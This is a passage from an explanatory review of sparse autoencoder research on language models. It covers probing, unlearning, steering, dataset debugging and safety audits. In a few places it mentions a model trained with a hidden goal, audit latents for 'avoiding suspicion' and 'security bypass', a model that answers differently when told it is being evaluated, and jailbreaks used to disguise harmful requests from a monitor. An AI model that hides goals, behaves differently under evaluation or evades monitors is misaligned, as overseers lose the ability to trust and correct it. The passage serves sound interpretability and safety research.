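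They then had GPT-4o mini write more spam messages modelled on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped, but for most probes the benefit shrank or reversed when there were 10 or 20 synthetic messages for each real one. SAE probes kept improving at those ratios. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the other probes began to learn the style of the generated text. SAE probes may be less prone to this, which would also fit Goodfire's result. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, though, so the finding may not extend to subtle misbehaviour.

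It is also unclear whether SAE probes perform well because of what the SAE has learned. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated their probing test with five latents per concept instead of one, their partly random SAEs still scored only 3 to 8% below fully trained ones. Good probe results are therefore weak evidence that an SAE's latents match the model's concepts.

Conversely, Kantamneni and colleagues note that a probe might gain little even from an SAE that had found all the model's true features. They had assumed that such features would make it easier to learn from scarce or faulty labels, but ordinary probes may already learn well enough to leave little room for improvement. In that case, their results would reflect the strength of linear probes more than the weakness of SAEs. They also accept that further work might improve SAE probes, provided that the baselines get the same effort,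 and they describe their study as one data point, not a case against SAEs as a whole.

They suggested testing this on models whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, on which probes beat the best SAEs, meet this condition. But those probes were trained on 2 million labelled activations and reached an AUC of 0.9999, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods perform when labelled data are scarce. Testing the researchers' original assumption would require training one classifier on the true features and another on the raw activations, each with only a few labelled examples.

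## Removing knowledge and steering behaviour with latents

Besides using latents as inputs to classifiers, researchers hoped to change what a model knows or says by turning latents up or down. In 2024, one MATS project tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model this way, and another tried to steer a model's writing towards a chosen topic. Editing latents worked to some extent in both projects, but other methods mostly did better.

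### Three ways to change a latent

To intervene on a latent, a researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, encodes the activation a, changes the latent's strength and decodes the result. The researcher then adds back the part of a that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and the rest of the model continues from there. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give these steps as equations. With f for the original strengths and f′ for the edited ones, they amount to:

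e = a − (W_dec f + b_dec)

a′ = W_dec f′ + b_dec + e

Everything the researcher did not edit cancels out. If latent i fired at strength fᵢ, has the decoder direction dᵢ and now gets the strength c, then

a′ = a + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Adding e back, as in the first-letter experiments, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting the result.

In the three-latent SAE from the beginning, the input (2, 0.5) activated one latent, whose direction is (1, 0), at strength 1.8. Zeroing this latent gives (0.2, 0.5), which removes only the latent's contribution. Clamping it to −5 gives (−4.8, 0.5). A ReLU latent's strength is never negative on its own, so such a clamp can push the activation well outside its usual range. A researcher can also skip the encoder and add a multiple of the decoder direction to every token, whether or not the latent fires there. Adding 5 times the direction gives (7, 0.5).

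### Unlearning hazardous biology

Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge while leaving the rest intact. The usual methods fine-tune the model's weights, and often leave it unclear whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge using latents that a person can inspect. Farrell and Lau did the project in MATS's sixth cohort, and their set-up later became one of the tests in SAEBench.

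The researchers used the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a public test of hazardous biology knowledge. Gemma 2B answered 44% correctly, but guessing among the four options would give about 25%. For each model, the researchers therefore kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 questions (13.5%) for Gemma 2B. The model answered 39 of these correctly in every order even without seeing the question, so some of the remaining questions still didn't require the knowledge being tested.

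The first experiment used a single Gemma 2B latent that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, and one question that activates it. Zeroing the latent left the probability of the right answer above 0.99, and clamping it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −20, the model switched to a wrong answer, which ended up with a probability above 0.99. The latent's highest activation on the biology questions was about 11, so the clamp had to go almost twice as far in the opposite direction. The model's answers to unrelated questions did not get worse at any setting down to −30.

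Zeroing may have failed because other latents and the SAE's error carried part of the same information, which a large negative value could outweigh. But the result is hard to interpret as forgetting, because a model without the knowledge should be unsure, and the edited model was confident in a wrong answer. Farrell and colleagues say the edit might have destroyed the old information or replaced it with something false.

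To cover more topics, they needed more latents. They measured how often each latent fired on text about hazardous biology and on Wikipedia text. They discarded latents that fired on more than a set share of Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the biology text. Suppose latent A fires on 8% of biology tokens and 3% of Wikipedia tokens, latent B on 5% and 0.2%, and latent C on 1% and 0%. The procedure drops A and ranks B above C.

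The researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 of these latents in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a standard fine-tuning method. RMU changes weights in three layers to distort activations on hazardous text while keeping activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

Clamping latents could remove as many correct biology answers as RMU did, but it also removed more correct answers on unrelated subjects, including US history, geography and computer science. The SAE seemed to do better than RMU on a second measure of side effects, the increase in the model's loss on general web text. The unrelated questions are probably more informative, because a clamp acts only where its latent fires, and the procedure picks latents that rarely fire on ordinary text. The average loss on web text would therefore stay low even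 if the edit did serious damage in a few places.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the decoder directions mattered. Whenever a selected latent fired, they clamped a randomly chosen latent in its place. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than the original method and raised the loss more. In Gemma 2B, it worked equally well. The SAE for that model may have mainly detected biology text, after which almost any large disturbance was enough to spoil the answer. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had suggested that RMU partly works this way too.

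These interventions leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE and recover the knowledge. The method could help only a company that keeps the weights private and gives users access through its own servers. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a great deal. Later papers on this approach include *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

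### Steering towards a measured effect

Steering usually means adding a vector to the residual stream so that the model writes about a certain topic or in a certain way. An SAE offers thousands of candidate vectors in its decoder directions. But *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), another project from MATS's sixth cohort, showed that the text that makes a latent fire can differ from the text its direction makes the model write. One latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on the month in dates such as "1st of January", but adding its direction made the model write the digits of years.

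They therefore used the SAE to measure what a steering vector does. They generated text with and without the vector, ran both sets of text through the model and the SAE, and subtracted the average latent strengths. The difference, y, shows which latents fire more often or more strongly on the steered text. After collecting such measurements for 50,000 vectors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any vector x:

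ŷ = xM + b

Column Mⱼ of the matrix M describes how each entry of x affects latent j, and b contains effects that occur with any vector. To target latent j, the method uses

s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescales s to length one. For example, suppose each unit of x's first number raises latent j by 3 and each unit of its second number raises it by 4. If the latent's decoder direction is (1, 0), adding it raises the latent by 3. The direction of Mⱼ is (0.6, 0.8), which raises it by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the most possible for a vector of length one. The second term of the formula counteracts the effects that steering tends to have regardless of the target.

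Chalnev and colleagues called this SAE-targeted steering and tested it on nine topics, among them weddings, London and anger. The model continued the words "I think", and GPT-4o mini rated how well each text matched the topic and how coherent it was. The researchers scaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. They compared their method with the plain decoder direction and with the average difference between activations on prompts that show the target behaviour and prompts that don't. The average scores, at the best steering strength for each topic, were:

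| Model | Difference of means | Decoder direction | SAE-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

SAE-targeted steering did best on seven of the nine topics in the smaller model. In the larger one, the difference of means did best on four topics and tied on another. Part of SAE-targeted steering's advantage may come from the scoring. Subtracting the Mb term raised the coherence ratings even without a target, possibly because it led the model to use more proper nouns and GPT-4o mini rated such text higher. Still, the SAE was more useful here for measuring the effects of steering than as a source of steering vectors, since the plain decoder directions had the lowest average in both models.

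### AxBench

Nine topics are too few for a general comparison. The study also did not compare steering with asking for a topic, because these models had no instruction training. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*, a much larger study. They used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The SAE method steered with the latent each description belonged to, while the supervised methods learned each concept from up to 144 synthetic examples.

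The model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Half of them served to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept if its rating for following the instruction falls to 0.

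| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
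| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it.

SAEs did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, but so did most other methods that add a fixed vector. Difference of means beat SAEs on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and in layer 31 of the larger model the two performed nearly equally. Linear probes, which had beaten SAEs at classification, made even worse steering vectors, so a direction that separates two groups of texts well evidently doesn't always change what the model writes.

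The design also depends on Neuronpedia's descriptions being right. AxBench included a detection test, in which SAE latents had an average AUC of 0.695 and linear probes 0.940. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent for each concept using the labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the SAE's AUC rose to 0.917. Many of the original latents therefore didn't match their descriptions well. But choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where the average score was 0.157. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

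### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that researchers should select latents by their effect on the output. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into token predictions, and keep the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. To calculate an output score, they strongly amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

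output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary" but has an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and when it was amplified at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High output scores were common in late layers and rare in early ones.

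Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B:

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench, but much of that improvement was present before they removed any latents. In their own test, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. They suggest that the rest came from different instructions or from using a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rate the answers.

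How the ratings are combined could also affect the scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating across answers first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both answers score 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2, although neither answer both includes the concept and follows the instruction.

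This makes it unsafe to compare their scores directly with AxBench's figures for other methods, but they do so when they say SAEs reached 90.7% of the best such method's score in layer 20. That percentage is relative to LoRA's 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630. The filtered average also covers only concepts with a suitable latent, and the other methods might have scored higher on those concepts too. Even so, the filter clearly helped in this test, though no version of it brought SAEs close to prompting.

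The output score appeared to matter less in 2026 retests. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with user-assigned tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each latent to the tag whose posts it best identified and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to have mattered more.

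But prompting also scored higher with the new labels and remained ahead of the SAEs. The concepts may have been easier than AxBench's original ones, which were used for LoRA's score. The method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for checking what a latent means than in products.

*From Input to Output* (2026) compared ways of filtering 500 AxBench concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In one method, a language model chose latents after reading descriptions of what activates each latent and how it affects the output. Averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, this selection scored 30.5% higher than filtering by output score and 23.2% higher than no filter. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than no filter, so its benefit on the 9B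 model may not carry over. The unfiltered score was only 0.14, so even a 23% gain leaves it far below the 0.73 that prompting had reached at this layer in AxBench.

### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The best-known case in which SAEs beat other methods involved suppressing a behaviour. In *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from using regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) in the code it generated. The problem came from a company that used language models to write software tests and had already tried improving its prompts and using a second model to rewrite the code. The researchers trained SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took about nine hours on one GPU. They then used latents to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. According to Wu and colleagues, the result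 was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method tested was better on one goal without being worse on another.

Smith and colleagues cited the negative results on unlearning and steering when their team changed its priorities, and they called the few successes of this kind "somewhat niche or contrived". They thought a concept as simple as "is a regex" was probably easy for SAEs to capture. A regular expression can be recognised from a few characters, whereas harmful intent can take almost any form. "Niche" seems fairer than "contrived", because the company had a real problem that simpler methods had not solved, though it had not put the SAE into production.

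## Finding unknown patterns in data and models

Classification, unlearning and steering all start from a known concept, such as spam or hazardous biology. But researchers often know that two sets of texts differ, or that a model behaves oddly, without knowing which concept would explain it. An SAE needs no labels and gives them thousands of candidate concepts, each with example texts to read.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this difference reconciles the conflicting evidence on SAEs. The negative results came from tasks where the concept was an input, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", and the positive ones from tasks where it was the output, as in "What predicts whether people click on a headline?" An unknown concept in this sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher didn't know beforehand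 that it predicts clicks.

### How the search works

The simplest search compares two groups of texts. A researcher runs both groups through a model and its SAE, and calculates for each latent:

difference = share of group A on which the latent fires − share of group B on which it fires

Suppose one latent fires on 400 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 10 of 1,000 harmful ones, while another fires on 550 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. The differences are 39 and 5 percentage points, so the researcher starts with the first latent. Its description and examples might suggest that harmless prompts are more often questions. The researcher then tests this without the SAE by counting the questions in each group.

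The final check is necessary because descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent on each of their datasets. On a task about Italy, the best latent had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent was probably good and the description wrong. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best latent had an AUC of 0.782 and seemed to respond to strings of numbers, so it probably picked up an accidental pattern in the dataset.

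Another reason to check is that a search over 65,536 latents makes 65,536 comparisons, and in small samples some of the differences will be large by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends pairing such searches with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that this check makes an SAE's flaws less damaging than they are in a classifier. Once researchers have named a concept, they can label the texts for it directly and ignore the latent. For example, a latent that misses a fifth of all questions can still lead them to count questions, and the count will be correct, whereas the same misses would be errors in a classifier. However, the check catches only false leads. If no latent covers the real difference, researchers won't know they have missed it.

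### Faults in labelled datasets

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found an unintended difference between harmless and harmful prompts while preparing data for a classifier of harmful intent. The harmless prompts came from the Alpaca dataset and the harmful ones from HarmBench. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The team then looked at the prompts and saw that Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A classifier trained on this data could have learned to detect questions instead of harm.

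The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing SAEs with probes, so the probes benefited from the discovery too. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem using probes alone, though they think they might have found it another way with more time. The SAE was useful here, but they didn't test a second method, so it may not have been necessary. They also note that because the fault is in the data, researchers can debug a dataset with an SAE for a different model from the one they plan to train.

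Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar faults and did test a second method. In one dataset, the task was to distinguish texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 on this task fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Because the probes read only the last token, this difference alone could produce a good score.

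They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe trained on the same task over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. The highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, which would have led them to the same fault.

The other dataset, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in an SAE of width 1 million had an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical, though CoLA labeled them grammatical. To estimate how common labeling errors were, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote contradicted CoLA's label for 25% of them.

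The vote can't definitively show which sentences are grammatical. The CoLA paper reports a similar check in which native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. Some of the extra disagreement here may come from the models' own standards of good English. Either figure is high enough to affect comparisons between classifiers whose scores differ by a point or two.

Here, too, an ordinary probe flagged sentences with wrong labels. But on sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA's label, the latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent SAE probe did, and that probe matched it more often than logistic regression did. A likely reason is that the probes had learned from the faulty labels, whereas the labels were used only to select the latent.

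On the full test set, however, the latent judged grammar about as accurately as the probes and CoLA's own labels. Suppose it is right on 75% of all sentences and on 60% of the quarter of sentences with wrong labels. It must then be right on 80% of the sentences that CoLA labels correctly. Such a latent is useful for finding suspicious labels, but replacing CoLA's labels with its predictions would introduce many new errors.

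Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find both faults before showing that a probe could reveal them. They already knew what to look for, which made the probing task easier than a real search. They acknowledge that SAEs still have two advantages. One is practical, since sites such as Neuronpedia already provide examples and descriptions for many latents, while a researcher has to produce them for each new probe. The other is theoretical, since a probe combines everything that separates the groups into one direction. If ChatGPT's texts ended in full stops and used more formal words, a probe's strongest examples might show only the full stops, whereas an SAE could have a separate latent for each difference.

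These cases also blur the distinction Peng, Movva and colleagues draw between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Training a probe requires labels for which group each text belongs to, but not an explanation of why the groups differ. Wherever labelled groups exist, researchers can therefore also discover unknown concepts by training a probe and reading the texts it scores highest, which makes this method a fair baseline for an SAE.

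Researchers have since used SAEs to search deliberately for signs of machine-written text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to find specific linguistic cues and builds classifiers from them. People who can read the cues may be able to reject unsuitable ones, such as the final full stop.

### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The best comparison with other discovery methods comes from outside the fellowships. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs, which takes texts with a measured outcome and proposes concepts that predict it. It has three steps:

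1. Train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on text embeddings.
2. Predict the outcome from the latents with an L1-penalised regression, and adjust the penalty until only the desired number of latents remains.
3. Have GPT-4o compare texts that activate each latent strongly and weakly, and write several descriptions of the difference. Keep the description that best predicts which texts activate the latent strongly.

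The method chooses latents by how well they predict the outcome, but the final product is a description. Movva and colleagues prove how much can be lost between the two. For any yes-or-no property of a text, they define a separation score:

separation = | average outcome with the property − average outcome without it |

For outcomes between 0 and 1, the separation of the latent and that of the described concept can differ by at most

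(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the latent and without the concept)

Suppose headlines that activate a latent win 60% of their comparisons with another headline, and other headlines win 40%, so the latent's separation is 0.20. If the description matches the latent with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.95, and 95% of headlines lack each property, the description's separation can be lower than the latent's by at most 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The description's separation is then at least 0.095. If precision falls to 0.80, this limit rises to 0.21, which is more than the latent's separation, so the proof no longer guarantees that the description predicts anything. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate description as well as a good latent.

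The researchers tested the method on pairs of headlines for the same article, on restaurant reviews with star ratings, and on speeches from the US Congress. They compared it with BERTopic, which groups embeddings into topics, and with two methods that depend more on language models. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini labelled new texts for each hypothesis.

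A hypothesis counted as significant if it still helped to predict the outcome when the other 19 were in the same regression. To allow for 20 tests, the researchers lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The numbers of significant hypotheses were as follows, with the cost and time for the speeches:

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
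| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 | 18 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 | 905 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 | 3 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 | 575 |

In total, 45 of the SAE method's 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method. The researchers let the other methods use up to 50 times as much money and time. Even with that budget, NLParam and HypoGeniC were limited to 20,000 training texts on reviews and speeches, far fewer than the SAE method used. The SAE method had its largest lead on headlines, where every method had the full training set.

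The SAE method's lead is much smaller in predictive power. On headlines, all 20 of its hypotheses together had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam's. On reviews it was slightly behind, explaining 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 78% for HypoGeniC. Movva and colleagues argue that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses nearly restate the question, such as that a reviewer was disappointed with the meal, while theirs mention food poisoning or dishonest business practices. The SAE method's main benefit was therefore a wider range of specific ideas, which suits a researcher looking for unknown concepts.

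Some of the hypotheses added to earlier findings. Headlines that expressed surprise got more clicks, and those that asked readers a question got fewer. A regression on phrases that an earlier study had linked to each party predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from a larger run of the SAE method raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant with the phrases in the regression.

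The SAE itself seems partly responsible for the quality of the hypotheses. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that hypotheses were worse when they skipped the SAE and selected entries of the text embeddings directly. This result provides little evidence about whether latents match a language model's own features, because the method only needs latents that are specific and easy to describe.

A search over a whole dataset can still miss patterns that hold in only part of it. For example, if headlines phrased as questions attract clicks on health stories but discourage them on political ones, the two effects could cancel out overall. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers name a condition, such as topic, and search for differences within it. They don't have to retrain the SAE, because its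 latents are fixed before the selection step.

### Searching a model's outputs and training data

The same search can reveal what language models learn from their training data. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a study of the human preference data that developers use to train chatbots. The study used an SAE to find which properties of an answer predicted that people would prefer it, and found that they often preferred toxic answers.

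Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed more general tools for this kind of data in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Jiang and Sun did the work in MATS, and their co-authors include Nanda and Lewis Smith, the first author of DeepMind's post. The team passes each text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents in a Goodfire SAE. The texts can come from any model, including one whose activations outsiders cannot access.

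Jiang and colleagues compared how often each latent fired on one model's answers and on those of other models to find out what distinguished that model. Grok-4, for example, pointed out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash programming problems with and without a message saying that it was being evaluated. Its answers showed explicitly structured reasoning 19 points more often with the message.

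As baselines, the researchers had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers and then summarise or group its descriptions. In a separate step, a language model checked every proposed difference by judging each answer for it. On average, the SAE's proposals corresponded to larger differences and cost between a half and an eighth as much to find. The researchers adapted the baselines themselves, so better prompts might reduce the gap. The SAE method also used a language model, which rewrote the descriptions of the top 200 latents and picked out the interesting ones, but the SAE narrowed down what it had to read.

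Another tool looks for concepts that unexpectedly occur together in one dataset, where there are no two groups for a probe to separate. It scores each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln [p(i and j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i and j)

Here p is the share of texts in which a latent, or both latents, fire. The score is 0 if the latents are unrelated and 1 if they always fire together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, all 10 contain emojis, and 10 other texts contain emojis. The score for the pair is ln [0.01 / (0.01 × 0.02)] / −ln 0.01, or about 0.85. The tool drops pairs whose descriptions have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", because they are expected to occur together.

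The researchers planted correlations of this kind, including one between Croatian and emojis, in a sample of ordinary text, and the SAE method recovered them. A language model given the same texts found the correlations only some of the time, and its success depended on the order of the texts.

The researchers then applied the tool to 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were correlated with latents for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers gave Tulu-3 new prompts to test whether it had learned to use the phrase. It had, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for programming problems of that form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained from the same base on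 other data, never used it.

This is a strong example because the final evidence comes from Tulu-3's behaviour and doesn't depend on the SAE, and because the language-model baseline missed the correlation. Still, a fixed phrase is easy to find, and counting repeated phrases might have found it with even less computation. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data. It is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers meant their model to learn it.

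The evidence for using SAEs to group texts is more mixed. Jiang and colleagues grouped solutions to school mathematics problems using only the latents related to step-by-step reasoning. The solutions fell into groups by style, such as those with "first" and "then", whereas ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic, such as money or time. But the SAE groups were less distinct. When a language model assigned solutions to groups using only the groups' descriptions, it put 55 to 75% of them back in the right SAE group, compared with more than 90% for two of the three groups from ordinary embeddings.

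Jiang and colleagues also had good results with SAEs on a task where the concept was known. When they searched for texts in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that actually repeated itself. Across six collections of text, SAEs matched or beat the other search methods, although they did best on text similar to their training data. Whether a concept is known is therefore only a rough guide to whether SAEs will help. Peng, Movva and colleagues likewise say they don't want to rule out using SAEs for known concepts.

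All these searches can find only concepts that the SAE has learned and somebody has described. Absorption can hide a general concept behind more specific ones, as it does for classifiers. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, possibly because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones. A developer using this SAE to look for dangerous behaviour could therefore miss the concepts that matter most.

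### Auditing models

An SAE trained on the model under study can also show what the model represents before it acts. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. The intervention is evidence of planning regardless of how they arrived at the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether another method would have led them to it.

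In a safety audit, the unknown pattern may be a model's hidden goal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to investigate a model that had one. Smith and colleagues said they were particularly excited about exploratory work of this kind, but they listed auditing as a sign of promise, not among the few successes with clear comparisons to baselines.

SAEs have since become part of Anthropic's assessments of its commercial models. SAE features were among the interpretability tools Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's February 2026 system card, a report on its safety and capabilities. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, describes a similar use for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate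 which latents influenced the model's behaviour. The latents had descriptions such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

Such latents could lead an auditor to examine a transcript that looks harmless. Their descriptions need the same checks as those of the latents for Italy and Obama-era headlines, but these checks are harder because attempts to avoid suspicion can't be counted the way question marks can. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that most evidence for interpretable latents comes from easily recognised patterns in text, which leaves open how well latents capture more abstract aspects of behaviour.

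A leading developer uses SAEs in its system cards, which shows that it finds them worth running but doesn't show that they catch problems other methods miss. In a fair test, two teams would get the same model with a hidden fault known to the testers, equal time and the same other tools, but only one team could use the SAE. Repeating this with different teams and faults would show how much the SAE adds.

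## The harmful-intent test and the mentors' decision to deprioritise

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a safety test before it changed its priorities in March 2025. Smith and colleagues, who included Nanda and Conmy, tried to detect users who ask a model for help with something harmful, including users who disguise the request in ways the classifier had not seen. Linear probes on raw activations detected them almost perfectly, while probes built on SAE latents did worse. The team found the result disheartening but says it alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported similar failures on other tasks.

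### A task chosen to suit SAEs

The team had put much of its effort into SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with problems such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new. It therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, where success was easy to measure and SAEs might have an advantage.

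Detecting harmful intent seemed a suitable test because a monitor has to recognise harmful requests even when they are disguised in ways its developers did not anticipate. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team expected a probe that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data, because it would rely on concepts such as danger or violence however the request was disguised.

To make the OOD test differ from the training data, the team changed both the sources of the prompts and the disguises:

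| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play prompts and a machine-generated string | Two others |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

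A prompt kept the label "harmful" even if its jailbreak worked, because the label describes the user's intent, not whether the model refuses. The harmless rewrites, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains, test whether a classifier wrongly flags innocent prompts because they include alarming words. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones to make the out-of-distribution test harder.

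All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team tried taking the highest value across all tokens in the prompt and using only the value at the marker that ends the user's turn. Taking the highest value was generally best, but using only the marker worked about as well. The model may gather information about the request at that marker, which would explain why pooling over tokens mattered less here than in Anthropic's study of biology prompts.

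### What the probes achieved

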